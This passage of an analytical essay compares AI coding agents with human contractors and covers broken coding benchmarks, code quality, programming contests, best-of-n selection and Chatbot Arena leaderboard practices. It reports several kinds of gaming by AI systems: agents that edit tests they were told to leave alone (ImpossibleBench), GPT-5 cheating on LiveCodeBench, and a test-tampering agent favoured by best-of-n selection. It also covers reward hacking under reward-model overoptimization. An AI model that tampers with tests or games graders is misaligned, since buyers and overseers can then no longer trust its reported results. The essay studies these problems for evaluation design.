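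METR found far fewer cases of tests rejecting correct patches. The maintainers in its study reviewed agents' patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could still be almost 20 per cent. The maintainers also used a stricter standard than the tests, so they may have rejected some patches that solved the problem. The review could also have missed faulty tests that reject many good solutions, if the patches the maintainers saw were not among them.

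OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Many of the broken tasks had overly strict tests or descriptions that left out requirements, which could lead a buyer to reject good work. Others had tests that let incomplete work through, so a buyer could accept it. Human reviewers named such tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks.

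Models had nevertheless gone from passing 23.3 per cent of these tasks to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. It could have done so by submitting incomplete solutions that the tests accepted, guessing missing requirements correctly, or reproducing solutions it had memorised.

A human supplier who delivered a working function under the wrong name would complain if it were rejected, and the buyer would probably pay. An agent in training can't dispute its score. If a developer trained an agent on the "get_annotation" task, a correct patch with a different name would score zero, and training would make the agent less likely to produce that patch. Over many such tasks, the agent could learn to guess what the tester had in mind, which would help it pass tests but might not help it follow a specification.

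### Why an agent with no costs might still fall short

An AI agent saves nothing by leaving out documentation, so a fixed-price builder's motive for skimping can't explain what METR's reviewers found.

The agents' faults don't look much like skimping either, because a supplier who wanted to save effort would have written less code. In the performance patches that Qi and colleagues studied, rejected patches tended to add more code and remove less than accepted ones. One rejected patch added a new component with 14 functions to store some user details for reuse. The maintainer turned it down within 90 minutes because the project already had a way to do this. In one of METR's August tasks, the agent's function checked the type of every input, which the human version did not do.

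Tasks could still compete for an agent's effort, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model, if the agent ran out of steps before it could tidy up its code. But Epoch AI lets each model generate up to two million tokens per task, and models have hardly ever reached that limit. Epoch introduced the limit in February 2026, after the runs that METR reviewed, so the agents in those runs may have had less room to work. A model may also have learned to stop early even when it has many tokens left.

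There are three other explanations. Training may never have rewarded the qualities that the tests leave out, so the model has learned no strong habit of providing them. Training may have rewarded passing at their expense, for example if quick, messy fixes passed more often than careful ones. Or the model may lack the ability to write better code, or the knowledge of what this particular project considers good. They lead to different predictions:

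| Experiment | Quality never rewarded | Passing rewarded at quality's expense | Lack of ability or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent for quality | Large improvement | Improvement, but the old habit may persist | Little improvement |
| Give it the project's standards and a reviewer's comments | Improvement, mostly from the reminder | Improvement, but faults return in later tasks | Large improvement if it lacked context, little if it lacked ability |
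| Compare the model before and after training on tests | Quality stays about the same | Quality falls as the pass rate rises | Quality is low before and after |

METR's comparison between models fits the first explanation fairly well. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same number of tests, but their code differed noticeably in quality. Passing tests therefore does not determine how good the rest of the work is, and something else in how the companies trained these models probably does. The August study is also consistent with this. Patches that passed the tests had poor documentation and formatting about as often as patches that failed, though the comparison includes only four passing patches.

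*ImpossibleBench* provides the clearest evidence for the second explanation. An agent that edits a test after being told to leave it alone is doing more than overlooking something nobody rewarded. Training that rewarded passing tests would explain this well, although Zhong and colleagues did not examine how any of the models had been trained. The evidence on ordinary code quality goes against the second explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code than its predecessor and also passed slightly more tests. Anthropic could have changed many things between the two models, so this doesn't rule out a trade-off between code quality and passing tests within a single training run.

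Some of the failures involve missing ability or context. The agent that built a second storage system apparently did not know about the first. Many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and these failures are more likely to be mistakes than extra work the agent neglected. Qi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Garg and colleagues (2025) on 81 performance bugs, in which an agent's success rate rose from 3 to 20 per cent when it had to measure the speed of its own fix. The information evidently helped, but the agent still failed four times out of five.

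The simplest experiment is to ask the agent for better work. On LiveCodeBench, stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating, so the model could already avoid it. Stricter instructions had much less effect on SWE-bench. There is little direct evidence on whether they improve code quality. For the August study, METR spent a few hours improving its agent's instructions, mainly on how to test and submit its work, and every patch that passed still had too few tests. This is some evidence that agents need more than a reminder, but the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR suggests that detailed instructions with good examples from the project might have helped.

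Review also seems promising. Qi and colleagues cite Watanabe and colleagues (2025), who found that projects merged most of Claude Code's patches, but nearly half of those only after human revision. If people made the revisions themselves, this shows that the patches were worth repairing, but not that the agent could repair them. Only nine of the 600 rejected patches sampled by Ehsani and colleagues involved an agent that had failed to follow a reviewer's instructions, but many of the others never had a reviewer.

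No experiment here gave the same model the same tasks with and without a request for quality, the project's written standards and a round of comments, and then had maintainers judge the results blind. Such a test would be fairly cheap, and a buyer could use the results to decide whether to write better instructions or pay for a reviewer. Separating the first two explanations would be harder because it requires copies of a model from before and after its training on tests, which usually only the developer has.

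If the problem lies in training, developers could reward the missing qualities directly. METR suggests that language models might judge these qualities, since tests can't measure whether documentation is clear. But using language models as judges in training introduces other distortions, such as a preference for long answers, and many maintainers already find agents' code too wordy.

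## Contests, leaderboards and choosing the best of many attempts

When METR tested coding agents, each agent made one attempt at each task. A buyer could instead collect many attempts and keep only the best. With human suppliers this is a contest, and economists have long argued about how many suppliers a buyer should admit.

### More rivals in programming contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analyzes records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In TopCoder's regular competitions, programmers have 75 minutes to solve three problems. The company divides the entrants, typically several hundred, into online "rooms" of up to 20 people. Every room gets the same problems, and programmers compete mainly with the others in their room. Automatic tests check whether a program works, and a working program earns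 more points the sooner the programmer submits it.

The rooms come close to an experiment. Nearly all had 15 to 20 people, and the number varied mainly because entrants didn't divide evenly or failed to turn up. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that had worked on the same problem and adjusted for the programmers' skill ratings. They had 9,661 results, one per problem in each room, for 645 problems from 2001 to 2007. They also separated problems from a single field, such as geometry, from those that combine several.

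| Effect of one more competitor | All problems | One field | Several fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Top score in the room | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Adding five competitors therefore lowered the average score by about 23 points, or 8 per cent. The effect on the top score across all problems was too small to distinguish from zero.

Boudreau and colleagues think that programmers try less hard when they have less chance of winning. The top score suffers less as a contest grows, because each extra entrant is another chance of an exceptional answer. That chance matters most when nobody knows the best approach. For example, one problem about basketball combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a program and 47 passed. A problem about stacking playing cards, by contrast, needed only a well-known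 series, and 82 per cent of its 264 submissions were correct.

Nobody measured effort directly, so the falling scores could have other explanations. Fault-finding by rivals explains little of the drop. After the programming stage, entrants can inspect a rival's code and earn 50 points by finding a test that it fails, and the rival loses all the points for that problem. Fuller rooms have more people looking for faults, but scores from before the fault-finding stage fell by almost the same amount.

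The evidence that more rivals improve the top score on multi-field problems is weaker, because the 2.2-point gain combines two imprecise estimates. The data show more clearly that extra rivals do less harm on these problems than on single-field ones.

### Why a buyer might invite only two suppliers

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, showed that a contest can make research possible when a buyer can't see how hard researchers work or prove in court how good their results are. An ordinary contract that pays for quality would fail because the buyer could later claim that the invention was poor. In a contest, she must pay a fixed prize for the best entry, so she saves nothing by criticising the entries. Taylor also found that the buyer should limit entry, because each researcher makes less effort as the number of contestants grows.

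A common textbook model, simpler than Taylor's, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. With n identical entrants and a prize of P, each one does best by spending

P(n − 1)/n².

For a prize of £100,000, two entrants would each spend £25,000, four would each spend £18,750 and 20 would each spend £4,750. Going from two entrants to 20 raises total spending from £50,000 to £95,000, but the buyer uses only one entry, and less than a fifth as much is spent on it.

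In Che and Gale's *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (2003), suppliers name their own prizes. According to the account of the model in *Innovation Contests*, each supplier develops a design and offers it at a price, and the buyer takes the offer with the largest gap between value and price. If one design is worth £100,000 and priced at £60,000, and another is worth £90,000 and priced at £40,000, the second wins. The loser doesn't recover its development costs. Che and Gale found that inviting just two suppliers is best in a large class of contests. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it, because a clear favourite can otherwise win without much effort and its rival has little reason to try.

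The TopCoder results suggest that this advice suits jobs with an established method better than open-ended ones. The theory also has exceptions. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier model and shows that some highly expert contestants may work harder when more people enter, because their best rival is likely to be stronger. TopCoder's scores show no sign of this. The 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points for each extra competitor and the median by only 1.7, but many of the lower scores were already near zero and couldn't fall much further.

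### What a grader picks from 16 attempts

With an AI agent, the provider or buyer can run the same model n times on one task and keep the attempt a grader scores highest. Researchers call this best-of-n selection. It needs no further training, and developers can add it to almost any model.

The grader's mistakes affect which attempt wins. Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus the grader's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning attempt scores about 2.5 on average.

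Its true quality averages only half that, because the winner is likely to be both a good attempt and one that the grader overrated. In general,

expected true quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

| Attempts | Score of the chosen attempt | Its true quality | True quality with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
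| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With this grader, the buyer needs 100 attempts to get what a perfect grader would find among 16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the overrating to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

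A buyer who wants to know how good the chosen attempt is can have it graded again. If the second grader's errors are independent of the first's, the new score will average the true 1.25. To make a better choice, she could average two independent grades for each of the 16 attempts before choosing, which would raise the average true quality of her choice to 1.44. A second grade would help much less if both graders tended to make the same errors.

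### When more attempts make the choice worse

In this example, the overrating grows with the number of attempts, but the chosen attempt still keeps getting better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that normally distributed errors alone can't make the chosen attempt worse. But they found that the true quality of a language model's answers rose and then fell as selection became stronger.

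Measuring this with human judges would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models. A small model then chose the best of n answers, and the gold model scored the choice. The result followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the improvement in the gold score over a single answer, and log is the natural logarithm. The expression under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selection shifts the answers from what the model usually writes. It grows slowly with n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and R peaks at d = α/(2β).

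For example, α = 1 and β = 0.25 would give:

| Attempts | d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of 16 attempts brings 90 per cent of the possible improvement, and choosing from 60,000 does about as well as choosing from four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they could be used to choose from more answers before the results got worse.

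Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep raising the score after the extra text has stopped helping.

A rare trick can have the same effect. Suppose one attempt in 100 has a true quality of −2 but fools the grader and always wins. The chance of getting at least one such attempt is 15 per cent with 16 attempts and 63 per cent with 100. If the other attempts are as in the earlier example, the chosen one's true quality averages 0.62 with four attempts, 0.77 with 16 and −0.62 with 100. A coding agent that tampers with its tests once in 100 runs might look safe enough when used once, but a buyer who runs it 100 times and keeps the highest score will usually select a run that tampered.

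The number of attempts at which quality starts to fall varies widely. Gao and colleagues' main experiments used labels without random errors. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human judges disagree over which answer is better. In that experiment, quality fell beyond 16 attempts.

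Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a developer who finds the peak doesn't need to check larger values of n for a higher one.

### How many attempts to make

To find the peak, a developer needs some information about true quality. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best number of attempts from a sample of answers that have both the grader's scores and true ones. A buyer could get the true scores by paying experts to judge a few hundred answers, then use the cheap grader for the rest.

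Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related the limit to the amount of data behind the grader. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed divergence (log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n), the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Increasing the number of attempts, K, beyond about log M brings no further benefit and may do harm, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader. Training the grader on more comparisons therefore justifies more attempts, but the gain is small. If the improvement from selection is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that improvement by only about 40 per cent.

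Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns M. They also used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and picked from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best achievable result and log M explained 99.0 per cent, which is too close to show which is correct. The results do rule out much faster growth, such as improvement proportional to M or to its square root. The pattern held when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, though the fit was slightly worse.

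Another option is to keep the same number of attempts but rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues also studied, picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 1, answers that score 3, 2 and 1 have chances of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives a random pick. A lower λ gives up some real quality but reduces the chance of choosing an answer that is far worse than its score indicates.

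*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied soft selection to models that control robots, where the benefit was modest. With 75 candidate actions and one kind of error in the predicted movements, soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and cut safety violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. The improvements were similar with the opposite kind of error. But no single setting of λ was best for both safe completion and violations under every kind of error, so a developer would have to tune it for each application.

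Developers can also change the scores before choosing. Regularised best-of-n deducts points from answers that differ from the model's usual ones. Using several reward models together reduces the problem, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says this doesn't eliminate it and is too expensive for many organisations. The paper instead recommends pessimism, which means trusting a high score less when the score is uncertain.

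### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection can also mislead people who compare models. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Their votes produce a public ranking that influences the press and the AI industry. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

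Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. They say Google, OpenAI and Amazon also benefited from extensive private testing.

If 27 versions are equally good and random variation in the votes gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated version will appear about 20 points better than it is. If the versions also differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will appear about 28 points better than the average version but will actually be about 14 points better. Testing many versions therefore helps a company find a better model, but it also exaggerates how good that model is. The leaderboard's operators could correct the exaggeration by rating the winner only on votes cast after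 it was chosen.

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for instance to three. In the example with equally good versions, a limit of three would cut the exaggeration from 20 points to about 8. Publishing all the scores would also let readers judge how much of a company's lead came from repeated tries.

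Testing private versions also gives a company data, because every contest shows it what people ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) together received 29.7 per cent. On some days, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests, about ten times the highest rate for a provider such as the Allen Institute for AI.

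A company can use such data to train a model specifically for the ranking. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Some of this gain may be real improvement at answering the public's questions. But the test resembles the training data, so the gain is weak evidence of how the model would do on other work.

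Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena, and they began the study after one of its models seemed to appear less often than others. They disclose this, and they also ran private versions of their own models to measure the benefit of doing so. They say that the leaderboard takes a lot of work to run and that its problems may have built up through a series of concessions to large companies. Chatbot Arena promised consistent rates of appearance in a December 2024 policy, but Singh and colleagues report that differences continued.

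### Copies of a model as contestants

Taylor's reason for limiting entry doesn't apply when all the entries come from one model. A programmer who sees 19 rivals may decide that winning isn't worth the effort, but a model's attempts don't affect one another unless somebody tells the model about them. The buyer still pays for each attempt, and more attempts give the grader more chances to choose a bad one.

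Providers can again be discouraged if several compete and the buyer pays only for the best result. Each provider buys its own computing, so a lower chance of being paid gives it a reason to use a cheaper model or a shorter run. In the textbook model, each provider would spend £25,000 against one rival but only £4,750 against 19. For a routine job, the buyer might do better to invite two providers and run a cheap check on both results.

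Copies of a model also produce less varied work than different programmers do. One TopCoder entrant wrote about a hard problem that "almost everybody solved it differently". Attempts by the same model may all start from the same misunderstanding. If three quarters of the variance in quality is shared by all the attempts, choosing the best of 16 with a perfect grader improves quality by only 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 if the attempts were independent. A buyer with a difficult and unfamiliar task may therefore get more from a few different models than from many runs of one.

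In TopCoder's fault-finding stage, an entrant who challenged a correct program lost 25 points, so guessing was risky, and TopCoder added every successful challenge to the tests for all the entries. A buyer could also have one AI agent look for inputs that break another's code, then run those inputs on every attempt before choosing one. This would help most with errors that a test can expose, and much less with unclear documentation or code that ignores a project's conventions.

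Training with GRPO is closer to a tournament, because it scores each answer against the rest of its group. The difficulty of the question largely cancels out, since all the answers in a group are to the same question. But the model doesn't adjust each answer in response to the others, as human contestants adjust to their rivals.

Training also makes winning behaviour more common. A trick that appears in one attempt in 100 stays that rare under best-of-n selection, but if it wins during training, the model becomes more likely to use it again, and it may eventually appear in most answers. Gao and colleagues found that true quality also peaked and then declined when they trained a model on the reward model's scores, using an older method than GRPO. They calculated that collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model during training should delay the decline, because the new reward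 model learns from the kinds of answers the language model now gives. Retraining would not remove the overrating that comes from random errors.
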